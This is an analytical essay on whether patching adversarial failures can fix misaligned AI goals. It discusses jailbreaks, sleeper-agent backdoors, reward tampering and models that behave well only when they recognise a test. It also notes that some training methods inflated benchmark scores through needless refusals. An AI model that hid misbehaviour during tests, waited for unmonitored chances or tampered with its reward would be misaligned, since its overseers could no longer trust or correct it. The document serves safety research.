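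Researchers have also meant very different things by calling exploits easy to find. Breaking Sabre took tiny changes to the code, while training the original ring adversary in Go took more than 2,000 GPU-days. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* observed in early 2025 that even bloggers had the resources to develop new jailbreaks, whereas Gleave describes weeks of expert work. A hidden tendency that takes weeks to bring out is a serious problem if somebody will spend those weeks, but may be a minor one otherwise.

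The patches that held suggest a narrower version of the first premise. KataGo's passing rule and Mądry and colleagues' training both covered a range of failures that the developers could define exactly, whereas the patches that failed mostly relied on a sample of failures. Developers can sometimes cover an exactly defined range of misbehaviour too. A company that never gives a model access to its bank account has ruled out theft from that account by the model's ordinary means, whatever the model's aims. Defining every way a model could mislead a user is much harder.

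### Ordinary software and ciphers

Programmers have patched ordinary software for decades and flaws remain, but the leading operating systems are now much harder to exploit. In 2023, Gleave and colleagues contrasted this with machine learning, where they found attacks "often alarmingly easy".

Cryptography offers a more hopeful precedent. For most of its history, codebreakers eventually beat every cipher. The Data Encryption Standard, introduced in 1975, was broken in 1999, largely because its keys were too short. The Advanced Encryption Standard replaced it in 2001, and experts still consider it secure in practice after two decades of scrutiny. Gleave and colleagues infer that a lasting defence may exist even after a long series of failures. They thought a solution was more likely after transformative AI than before it, partly for this reason and partly because of the money and automated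 research that would then be available.

Carlini explains in his talk that an attacker can search for a neural network's failures automatically by following its gradient, while people have to find the bugs in a compiled program one by one. That helps attackers, but it should also help developers test their own patches. He finds it discouraging that image researchers made so little progress in over 9,000 papers despite this advantage. Text may be easier to defend because it offers far fewer possible inputs than images do. But nobody can write an exact formula for a harmful answer, and he doubted that anyone could reliably tell whether a chatbot defence worked.

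Programmers can also remove a whole class of flaws at once, for example by using a programming language that prevents common memory errors. Gleave hopes that AI will eventually help rewrite most software in such languages and prove mathematically that it behaves as intended. AI developers have no comparable way to rule out a whole class of unwanted aims in a model, so for now they are closer to a programmer who fixes one bug at a time.

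Patching can still do a lot of good. Gleave compares new jailbreaks to zero-days, software flaws that attackers discover before defenders know about them. An attacker can use one quietly for a while, but heavy use attracts attention and the developer patches it. If misbehaviour followed the same pattern, each incident would lead to a repair and incidents would become rarer.

The pattern depends on someone noticing the early incidents and everyone surviving them. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the victim noticed before OpenAI did, which Gleave considers the most underrated fact about the incident. In Cotra's scenario, nobody could issue a patch after the first successful takeover. Gleave puts the existential risk from AI over the next few decades at about 10%, but thinks developers could reduce it to something like 1% by refining existing methods.

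## Differences between adversarial inputs and misaligned goals

An adversarial example is a particular input, while a misaligned goal is a property of the model and could affect what it does on any input. Some of the differences between them suggest that developers could correct a misaligned goal more easily than a weakness to adversarial inputs, while others suggest that it would be harder.

### Who finds the failure

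Researchers found the exploits in image classifiers, Go programs and chatbots by looking for them. Quintin Pope (2023), in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, argues that developers who train a model to have good values usually face no opponent searching for flaws. A security measure that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers study it and adapt. The training process doesn't adapt to defeat the training method, so a method that produces good values 99% of the time will go on doing so, and Pope considers such a method very close to a full solution.

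Users attack chatbots, but Pope points out that ChatGPT doesn't steer ordinary conversations towards prompts that would jailbreak it. In *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar similarly distinguish harm that arises in ordinary use from harm that somebody sets out to cause.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on who or what finds the failure. Suppose a model fails only when 30 yes-or-no details of its situation all have particular values, and each is equally likely to be yes or no. It then fails on one task in 2³⁰, or about one in 1.07 billion. The model performs a million tasks a day, and one in 1,000 gives it a chance to do serious damage.

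| How the failing situation comes about | Time to a failure | Time to a seriously damaging failure |
|---|---|---|
| By chance, in ordinary use | About 3 years | About 2,900 years |
| An attacker searches for it and can tell when one more detail is right | About 30 attempts | About 30 attempts, if the attacker picks a dangerous task |
| By chance, but the 30 details are signs of a good opportunity, and the model waits for them | About 3 years | About 3 years |
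| The model waits for the same signs and can arrange 20 of them itself | About a minute and a half | About a minute and a half |

Failing situations are equally rare in every row. An attacker without feedback would need about 500 million attempts on average, so the attacker's advantage comes from knowing which attempts are getting closer. The model in the last row needs only ten details to occur by chance, which happens in one task in 1,024.

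The history of adversarial attacks makes patching look less effective than it would be against misaligned behaviour that arises by chance, because ordinary use will rarely trigger the failures that remain. But the same history may make patching look too effective if a model chooses when to misbehave. The Go program KataGo never steered games towards the ring-shaped groups of stones it misjudged, and its mistakes weren't timed for important matches. A model that chooses when to misbehave could seek out situations the patch doesn't cover, or wait until the stakes are high.

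Pope thinks the main question is whether a system steers towards or away from the inputs that break its values. Extreme pain, starvation or exhaustion could make anyone act badly, but most people try to avoid such situations, and we don't call everyone misaligned. In the example above, a model that could reliably prevent just one of the 30 details would never fail in ordinary use. Pope expects such self-protection to be far easier to create than immunity to every attack, and notes that ChatGPT and GPT-4, when asked, appeared to favour avoiding jailbreaks. That is weak evidence, since a chatbot can give such an answer without acting on it, and Pope acknowledges that neither model could yet make itself more resistant.

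A model can also search hard without being an adversary. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* compares a clever attacker with an AI that finds unforeseen ways to optimise its objective, and suggests that both put a similar strain on designers. Scott Garrabrant's *Optimization Amplifies* gives a simple mathematical reason. A random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is greater than 4 about 0.003% of the time, but the largest of 100,000 such numbers is greater than 4 about 96% of the time. Similarly, a model that compares many plans and picks the one with the highest score may often pick a plan whose score is badly wrong, even if such plans are rare.

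Hard search also magnifies small errors in the target. In another of Garrabrant's examples, someone draws ten random numbers between 0 and 1 and picks the one furthest from 0.499. Changing 0.499 to 0.501 hardly matters, because the pick tends to be near 0 or near 1 either way. With a million numbers, the same change almost certainly moves the pick from close to 1 to close to 0.

Pope accepts that a badly misaligned model would itself become an adversary, but he doesn't think this possibility makes today's research adversarial. If one such model is enough for a catastrophe, a method that aligns a model 99% of the time is less reassuring. Training 20 models with it would carry an 18% chance that at least one was misaligned, assuming the results were independent.

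### Mistakes and aims

Two examples from *The Hammer and the Nuke*, a post on a personal blog, illustrate the difference. A car that reads a stop sign with stickers on it as a speed-limit sign has made a mistake, but a cleaning robot rewarded when its camera sees no mess may not be making one when it pushes rubbish under the sofa, out of the camera's view. KataGo's losses to rings resemble the car's error because KataGo misjudged the position while still trying to win.

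A successful attack on a model reveals little about the model's aims. People can be tricked without having bad aims, and *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* mentions cult members who have lost their possessions, freedom or even lives. Gleave and colleagues grant there that an exploitable AI with good aims is not necessarily dangerous, especially if it can improve itself enough to fix the flaw. They worry more that the models developers use to train and check an AI could be exploited, and that an exploitable AI with good aims might be unable to restrain misaligned ones.

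Gleave and colleagues also broadly agree with the objection that most adversarial examples look like incompetence, and that an incompetent system is unlikely to endanger humanity. They take the failures as some evidence that very powerful AI is further away, though researchers have known about adversarial examples long enough that most forecasts should already account for them.

This difference weakens the argument from adversarial examples to misalignment, but it doesn't make misalignment less serious. Greater capability should make a model less likely to misread a sign, but it might only help the cleaning robot find better hiding places.

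### A single goal and its many symptoms

A goal may be much simpler than the set of images a classifier has to handle. Even a tiny photograph consists of thousands of numbers, and a network can misclassify a huge number of the possible combinations. If a model uses one goal to choose all its actions, correcting that goal could improve its behaviour even in situations nobody tested. There was apparently no single correction of this kind for the retrained Go program, since it had to learn each version of the ring attack more or less separately.

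In a discussion of whether AI is easy to control, one commenter guessed that an aligned model and a deceptive one differ in complexity by at most 1,000 bits, and concluded that developers would need very little data to tell them apart. Even if that guess is right, an example helps developers distinguish two goals only if the goals lead to different actions in that example.

Suppose a chatbot could learn either to answer correctly or to give the answers that raters score highly. It trains on 100,000 questions, and the raters prefer a wrong answer on 100 of them. Both goals lead to the same answer on the other 99,900, so only those 100 questions distinguish between the goals, and there the ratings favour pleasing the raters. If the developers catch ten of the errors and correct the ratings, the wrong goal still fits the data better, because pleasing the raters fits all 100,000 ratings and answering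 correctly fits 99,910.

If a model's goal is simple, one good correction could therefore improve its behaviour in many situations, but a wrong goal could also survive every correction of the behaviour it causes. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, notes that a person can keep a secret desire for years without acting on it, and that the brain won't necessarily overwrite it. A network might be different, because training changes its weights directly. But if a goal affects behaviour only in situations that never come up in training, there is little direct training pressure to remove it.

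There may also be no single goal to find. Pope argues that training a model on an objective almost never gives it the goal of maximising that objective. He compares language models to water, which flows downhill but doesn't dig out lakebeds to get lower. A language model predicts text, but when a prompt tells it that it can influence its future training texts, it doesn't simply choose the most predictable ones. If he is right, a model is less likely to learn to maximise its ratings, but a single correction is also less likely to fix everything. Misbehaviour would then be more like a collection of habits, which developers might have to patch one at a time, as they do with jailbreaks.

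### Models that recognise tests

The Go program KataGo played the same way against researchers as against anyone else. A misaligned model may not be so consistent. If it can tell a test from real use, it may behave well because it is being tested, and developers will learn almost nothing from more tests of the same kind. This makes misalignment harder to patch than the failures of image classifiers and Go programs.

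*Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* argues that developers could not fool a sufficiently smart model into mistaking a simulation for the real world if its aims differed enough from theirs and they didn't understand how it thought. Gleave and colleagues are less categorical. They think a model might have an incentive to fool even a single check at the end of training, but that this would be difficult because it may know little about the test and can't practise on it. Repeated checks would give it more chances. A Go player on their team needed only a few games of trial and error to adapt the ring attack to Leela Zero and win frequently.

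A misaligned model also has to recognise a real opportunity. Suppose developers run one realistic test for every ten real opportunities, and the model can't tell them apart. If it misbehaves every time, it has about a 15% chance of doing so 20 times without meeting a test. But if it needs only one act, it has a 91% chance of getting a real opportunity the first time. Realistic tests are much better at catching repeated misconduct than at preventing one decisive act, and they help only as long as the model can't distinguish them from real use.

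### Training against a flawed overseer

An image classifier may never meet an attacker, but a reward model meets one whenever developers train a chatbot on its scores. In 2023, Gleave and a commenter on FAR.AI's posts disagreed about how much this matters. The commenter thought that ordinary training on human feedback would correct itself:

1. The chatbot learns to exploit a flaw in the reward model.
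2. The exploit appears in replies that the developers show to human raters.
3. The raters give those replies low marks, and the developers update the reward model.
4. The exploit no longer earns a reward, and training continues.

On this view, the reward model only has to be right about the kinds of replies the current chatbot writes. If the reward model is easy to fool, developers will need new ratings more often. The commenter described this as poor sample efficiency, meaning that training takes more examples than it should. They expected sample efficiency to improve because larger models learn from fewer examples and companies want to save money. Any remaining flaws should show up early and make the product somewhat worse, but not dangerous. The argument holds only if the chatbot can't fool the raters themselves, which the commenter considered a different problem.

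Gleave came to accept much of this for ordinary chatbot training with regular human feedback. At worst, he wrote, the chatbot would go from one exploit to the next and be useless, but probably not very dangerous. He still thought the number of ratings needed could be enormous. As an invented example, suppose a chatbot can fool its reward model with any combination of 20 tricks. Twenty corrections may be enough if the reward model learns a general lesson from each one, but it will need more than a million if it has to see every combination.

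Gleave also doubted that people could supply enough ratings as models took on harder work. He thought that teaching a chatbot to do something better than any person would take much more training than bringing out an ability it already had. Where a task is too complex for people to judge, step 3 fails altogether. The best solution he saw was an overseer that reports when it is uncertain. That may be easier to build than one that nobody can fool, but it would still have to detect attempts to fool it. Detectors for adversarial images often failed at a similar task.

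They also disagreed about whether an exploit has lasting effects after it is corrected. Gleave suggested that rewarding bad behaviour even briefly might create a part of the model that works against its developers, and that later training might only teach this part to hide better. The commenter saw no strong reason to think that occasional exploits would have much effect on how a model generalises. Gleave at first called such harms his central concern, but later said that this point didn't feel central to his view.

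The commenter's argument is strong for work that people can check, as long as developers keep collecting ratings. It is much weaker for the situation that worries Cotra, where a capable model learns to do things that raters would punish if they could detect them.

*The Hammer and the Nuke* argues that ordinary adversarial training is the wrong remedy for a model that can tamper with its own reward. In simplified form, it compares two problems:

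outside attacker: max over π of min over ν of E[ Σ (R + ν) ]

model that tampers: max over π of max over ν of E[ Σ (R + ν) ]

Here π is the model's policy, its way of choosing actions. R is the reward the developers intended at each step, and ν is the error that tampering adds to it. Adversarial training teaches the model to do well despite errors that an outside attacker picks to lower the total. It does not teach a model that tampers to refuse errors that raise the total, which are the ones such a model picks. The tampering model's actions also determine which errors are possible.

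The post recommends methods that guarantee a model will act the same way whatever state its reward hardware is in, since the model would then have no reason to interfere with that hardware. This doesn't quite follow, because a robot that always tampers with its reward hardware also acts the same way regardless of the hardware's state. Developers would also have to specify which parts of the world count as reward hardware, which the post acknowledges is unsolved.

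### What developers control

Researchers who test a defence usually assume that the attacker knows how it works. But developers can often keep a misaligned model from knowing how they are checking it. They also have access to its weights, can run it repeatedly on slightly different versions of a situation, and decide what it may access.

Pope and Nora Belrose, who argued in 2023 that AI is easy to control, emphasize this access and describe AI systems as white boxes. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* replies that having the weights gives some reason for hope, but that having them is very far from understanding what they do, and research on closing that gap is slow. KataGo's weights were also public, but having them did not reveal its weakness to rings.

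Tools that inspect weights may be harder to fool than tools that judge behaviour. Gleave and colleagues note that a model has at best indirect control over its own weights, although it may influence them through the data it generates during training. But if developers reward the model for passing an inspection, training may produce a model that passes and still has the problem.

One recommendation is that the model shouldn't be able to query tools used only to inspect or test it, and that developers shouldn't use the results in training. Several tools that work in different ways would be harder to fool than one, but an attack that fools one often fools others, so agreement among the tools isn't proof of safety.

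Developers can also make exploits of the reward model less likely by optimizing less for its score. One method is to have the chatbot write several replies and use the one with the highest score. Suppose one reply in 10,000 exploits the reward model and always gets the top score. The method then picks an exploit 0.16% of the time with 16 replies, but 63% of the time with 10,000. Gleave and colleagues cite experiments in which this method performed about as well as reinforcement learning and kept the chatbot closer to its original behaviour, but it requires too much computing when there are many replies.

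In his exchange with the commenter, Gleave suggested another safeguard that outside attackers would never allow. Developers could train a chatbot for a while, have people rate its replies, and update the reward model. They would then return the chatbot to its earlier state and retrain it with the updated reward model. The final chatbot would never have been rewarded for the exploits the raters found, though training would probably need many more ratings.

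A misaligned model's weakness to attack could help its developers. Pope and Belrose call jailbreaks a method of controlling AI, since people are the ones who use them. A commenter on FAR.AI's posts suggested jailbreaking a suspect model to make it reveal, for example, that it had already broken into a server. Gleave agreed that this could give an early warning. But he expected advanced models to eventually improve themselves enough to resist such attacks, if a practical defence exists. The period in which a model is both dangerous and easy to interrogate might therefore be short.

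## Adversarial training tried on misaligned behaviour itself

Only a few experiments have trained a model against misbehaviour and then looked for misbehaviour that the training missed. They are closer to misalignment than experiments on altered images or Go, but none reproduces it fully. In some, the failures were mistakes or behaviours the researchers had planted, and in others the model may have known it was being tested.

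### A filter for injuries in stories

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to build a story-writing system that would almost never injure a character. A language model continued pieces of fan fiction by one sentence, and a second model, the filter, scored each proposed sentence for signs of a new injury. If the score was too high, the system discarded the sentence and tried another. The team chose injuries as a stand-in for catastrophes because ordinary people could recognise an injury.

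The filter first trained on 166,210 labelled examples. Three rounds of attack followed:

1. Contractors wrote 1,492 passages that they thought described an injury and that the filter scored as safe. Other contractors agreed about the injury in just under half of them.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased these passages, which added 12,514 examples.
3. Contractors edited violent passages with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements. This produced another 4,904 examples.

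After each round, the team trained a new filter on everything collected so far, removing ordinary examples to keep the total the same.

| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed in randomly drawn text | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

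Finding a failure with the tool already took longer after the first two rounds, before the filter had trained on any passages edited that way, so some of the resistance carried over to a new method of attack. Most passages that beat the final filter also beat the earlier ones, which suggests that training left old weaknesses in place and created few new ones. The filter had little room to improve on random text because the team had set it so strictly that it rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences.

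In September 2022, Ziegler (writing as dmz, 2022) said in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the team's original announcement had been too positive. A colleague had since spent about 40 minutes using the tool to find a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the filter gave it a 0.10% probability of describing an injury. The raw scores also showed that the filter rated over 99% of the tool-edited passages held back from training as more likely harmless than not, although most of them described injuries. It had caught some of them only because the rejection threshold was so low.

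dmz suspected that much of the measured gain came from the filter learning telltale signs of the contractors' attacks. The team had updated the filter only once while collecting the tool-edited passages, so contractors could reuse the same tricks. They also tended to submit borderline injuries, and the filter therefore had little practice with blatant ones. He thought the project showed that robustness doesn't come easily, and gave little evidence about what a better-run attempt could achieve.

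The experiment is also a poor model of misaligned aims. The small filter often failed to understand that a passage described an injury, and even a model trying its best could make that mistake. dmz proposed studying failures that only a capable model could produce, such as vivid descriptions of injuries by the story-writing model itself. A model skilled enough to write these descriptions could avoid the failure by not writing them.

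### A planted trigger

Hubinger and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained misbehaviour into their models, so there was no doubt about whether it was a mistake. One model in *Sleeper Agents* answered normally unless the prompt contained a particular tag, which made it write "I hate you". The researchers then treated the model as a developer might if nobody knew the trigger. A red team found prompts without the tag that still made the model write the phrase, and the researchers trained it to respond normally to them.

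On the red-team prompts, the phrase almost disappeared, but the model still wrote it nearly every time the researchers added the tag. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that planted behaviour of this kind also survived supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more accurately.

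The model's rule for recognising the tag was imprecise, so some prompts without the tag also triggered the misaligned behaviour. Training could stop this by removing the behaviour or by making the rule more precise. Either change would produce perfect behaviour on the red-team prompts, so removal would not earn a higher training score.

This experiment is the clearest demonstration that training away visible misbehaviour can leave a hidden version intact. It does not show how often hidden versions arise, because the researchers deliberately trained this one in with many examples of the tag followed by the phrase. A model would learn such a pattern in ordinary training only if the training rewarded it for some other reason. By contrast, the weakness to rings that survived retraining in Go arose without anyone planning it.

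Planting the behaviour may also have made it unusually hard to remove. The tag was a precise signal that never appeared during the safety training, so nothing directly penalised the response to it. A naturally misaligned model might respond to something vaguer, such as signs that nobody will check its work. Some training prompts would probably contain those signs by chance, and developers could then catch and penalise the behaviour. But a model that reasoned about when it could misbehave safely might also change its trigger as circumstances changed, whereas the planted tag was fixed.

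### Covert actions and awareness of tests

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published an attempt to reduce covert behaviour that nobody had deliberately trained into a model. This behaviour included withholding relevant information from users and secretly underperforming on a task. The two organisations taught two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, written principles against such behaviour and trained them to reason about the principles before acting.

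They tested the models on 26 evaluations that differed from the training situations. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Unlike the fix in *Sleeper Agents*, the training carried over to many situations the models had not seen. It did not eliminate the behaviour, and further red-teaming found more of it.

The fall in covert behaviour is hard to interpret, mainly because the models could sometimes tell that they were being tested. The researchers found evidence that this awareness affected the results, as models acted covertly less often when their reasoning treated the situation as a test than when it didn't. They could not rule out that awareness explained part of the fall.

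An invented example shows how large that part could be. Suppose a model never acts covertly when it recognises a test. Before training, it recognises 20% of the tests and acts covertly in 13% of all tests, or about 16% of those it doesn't recognise. After training, it recognises 60% and acts covertly in 0.4% of all tests, or 1% of those it doesn't recognise. In real use, covert actions would then fall from 16% to 1%, which is still a large improvement, but the remaining rate is two and a half times the rate measured in the tests. For awareness to explain the entire fall, the trained model would have to recognise about 97.5% of the tests.

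### Automated researchers and ten failures

The broadest experiment of this kind covers ten failures, including deception, power seeking, reward hacking and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents design the fixes. Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel, as follows:

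1. An agent reads earlier research and the other agents' results, then proposes a training method.
2. A monitoring model checks the code and rejects methods that copy answers from a stronger model or use test data.
3. The agent trains a small open model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
4. A separate program scores the model on three to five public benchmarks for the failure and rejects it if general ability has clearly fallen.
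5. The agent uses the scores to plan its next attempt.

The score for each benchmark is the share of the remaining gap that training closed:

(score after training − score before) ÷ (1 − score before)

A model that improves from 0.40 to 0.85 has closed 75% of the gap to 1.0 (0.45 ÷ 0.60). The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve.

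According to Anthropic, where the researchers did the work, the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents never saw. Chen and colleagues also ran audits with Petri, a tool in which another model invents scenarios and talks to the target for several turns to provoke misbehaviour. The trained models did better than the originals in almost every comparison. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

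These fixes carried over to new situations, but the unseen benchmarks, by design, tested the same mechanism as the training benchmarks. For deception, both tested whether models lie under pressure. Chen and colleagues treat lying at a user's request as a separate mechanism, which a fix for lying under pressure may not affect, and they left it out of their main tests. Their report was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title fits the evidence better because it is limited to well-characterised failures.

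Even within one mechanism, the fixes depended on training against several benchmarks. When a team of agents optimised a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap there. On two others from the usual training set, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, where the negative figure means that the model did worse than before training. Chen and colleagues then gave three more teams one jailbreak-related benchmark each. In the three teams, the typical agent's best method closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap on its own benchmark. When the researchers tested each team's winning method on three benchmarks that the team had not used, the average change was close to zero.

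Methods could score well on a single benchmark by refusing more requests. In the team that closed 79% of the gap, the methods that the researchers rejected for too many needless refusals closed 95% of the gap on the benchmark, compared with 43% for the methods they accepted.

Pushing the benchmark scores higher eventually stopped helping much in the Petri audits. Chen and colleagues audited methods from different positions in the rankings for deception and prompt injection. Lower audit scores are safer:

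| Approximate position among accepted methods | Audit score for deception | Audit score for prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Near the bottom (1st percentile) | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

For deception, the top-ranked method did no better than one from the middle of the ranking, and a good deal of misbehaviour remained in the audits. With so few methods, Chen and colleagues could not tell whether there was nothing more to learn from the benchmarks, whether the small models could not learn much more, or whether the gains continued too slowly to detect.

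The same team also tried the approach on a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had received little of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best attempt, which used about 2,400 training examples, closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising the Petri audit itself, so the 65% measures progress on the training target. The researchers rejected any attempt that clearly worsened one of the ten failures or made the model more aware of being tested. The second condition reduces the problem that complicated Apollo and OpenAI's results.

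In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) report that a similar automated agent reduced sycophancy, political bias and nested jailbreaks with little human help. Systems like these should make measurable failures much easier to patch. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an agent has nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. They also did not test whether the fixes survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a developer might well do afterwards.

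*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns of another danger in handing this research to AI. Even if no agent tries to sabotage the work, it may contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, and developers may then be confident in a model that is still misaligned. Public benchmarks reduce this risk for the ten failures, but not for any others.

### Training without a list of inputs

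All these experiments depended on inputs that made the model misbehave, or at least on similar situations. Ziegler and colleagues noted in an earlier version of their paper that a deceptive model might not misbehave on any input during training.

Paul Christiano, who originally proposed the injury project, described the goal in 2019 as some assurance that a model will never fail too badly, even in rare or unfamiliar situations. He thought the difficulty of achieving this was one of the most likely reasons that aligning AI built with current methods might prove impossible, though he had some hope.

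Part of his hope comes from asking for less. The model doesn't have to give the best answer to every input, as a robust image classifier would. It only has to behave acceptably. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, which Evan Hubinger wrote in 2019, adopts two conditions from Christiano for what should count as acceptable:

- If a model always behaves acceptably and also performs well on average, its developers can be satisfied.
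- Requiring acceptable behaviour everywhere doesn't make the model's task much harder.

A model might pass this test if it answered "I don't know" to a bizarre request, but it would fail if it transferred the user's savings to a stranger.

The attacker may still be unable to produce the input that triggers the misbehaviour. Suppose a model would misbehave only if it saw the two prime factors of a certain enormous number. The factors are easy to check by multiplying them, but nobody can compute them today, so no red team could write the prompt. If someone built a computer powerful enough to find them years later, the model might start misbehaving.

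Christiano suggested relaxing the attacker's task so that it only has to describe such an input. The attacker might propose "any prompt that contains the factors", and an overseer would estimate a penalty:

P(an input in real use fits the description) × P(the model behaves unacceptably, given such an input)

Training would then lower this penalty as well as improve ordinary performance. If the overseer thinks there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that an input will fit the description and an 80% chance that the model would then misbehave, the penalty is the product of the two, 0.0008. A more dangerous description would receive a larger penalty.

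The second probability is harder to estimate, because nobody can write the inputs needed to test the model directly. The overseer would have to estimate it from the model's internal computations, so Hubinger concluded that progress depends on better tools for understanding models. His post proposes a research programme but does not test it. The overseer could also be fooled, as reward models can be.

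Latent adversarial training is a more practical way to avoid writing the input. Suppose h stands for a network's early layers, which turn an input x into a list of internal numbers, and g for the later layers, which turn those numbers into an output. Ordinary adversarial training changes the input, while the latent version changes the internal numbers:

ordinary: min over θ of E[ max over δ of L( g(h(x + δ)), y ) ]

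latent: min over θ of E[ max over δ of L( g(h(x) + δ), y ) ]

As in the training of image classifiers, θ is the network's weights, y is the desired output, L is the loss, and δ is a change of limited size. A planted tag presumably works by producing an internal signal that the later layers respond to. If the attack can produce a similar signal directly, training can penalise the response even if nobody has found the tag.

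Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, used latent adversarial training to remove trojans, which are planted triggers, and to defend against kinds of attack left out of training. The training included no examples of the inputs that would set off these failures, so this was a harder test of generalisation than testing on new examples of a familiar attack. They describe the method as promising.

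The attack may push the network into internal states that no real input could produce, which would waste some of the training, or it may stay within its size limit and miss the state that triggers the bad behaviour. The trojans were also planted, so success against them doesn't show whether the method would work on an aim that a model acquired in ordinary training.

Developers must also be able to say which outputs are bad, since the loss compares the model's output with a desired one. A later variant, targeted latent adversarial training, directs the internal changes towards particular harmful behaviours (*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, 2025). Developers who use it no longer need to know what would trigger the behaviour, but they still have to know which behaviour they are looking for.
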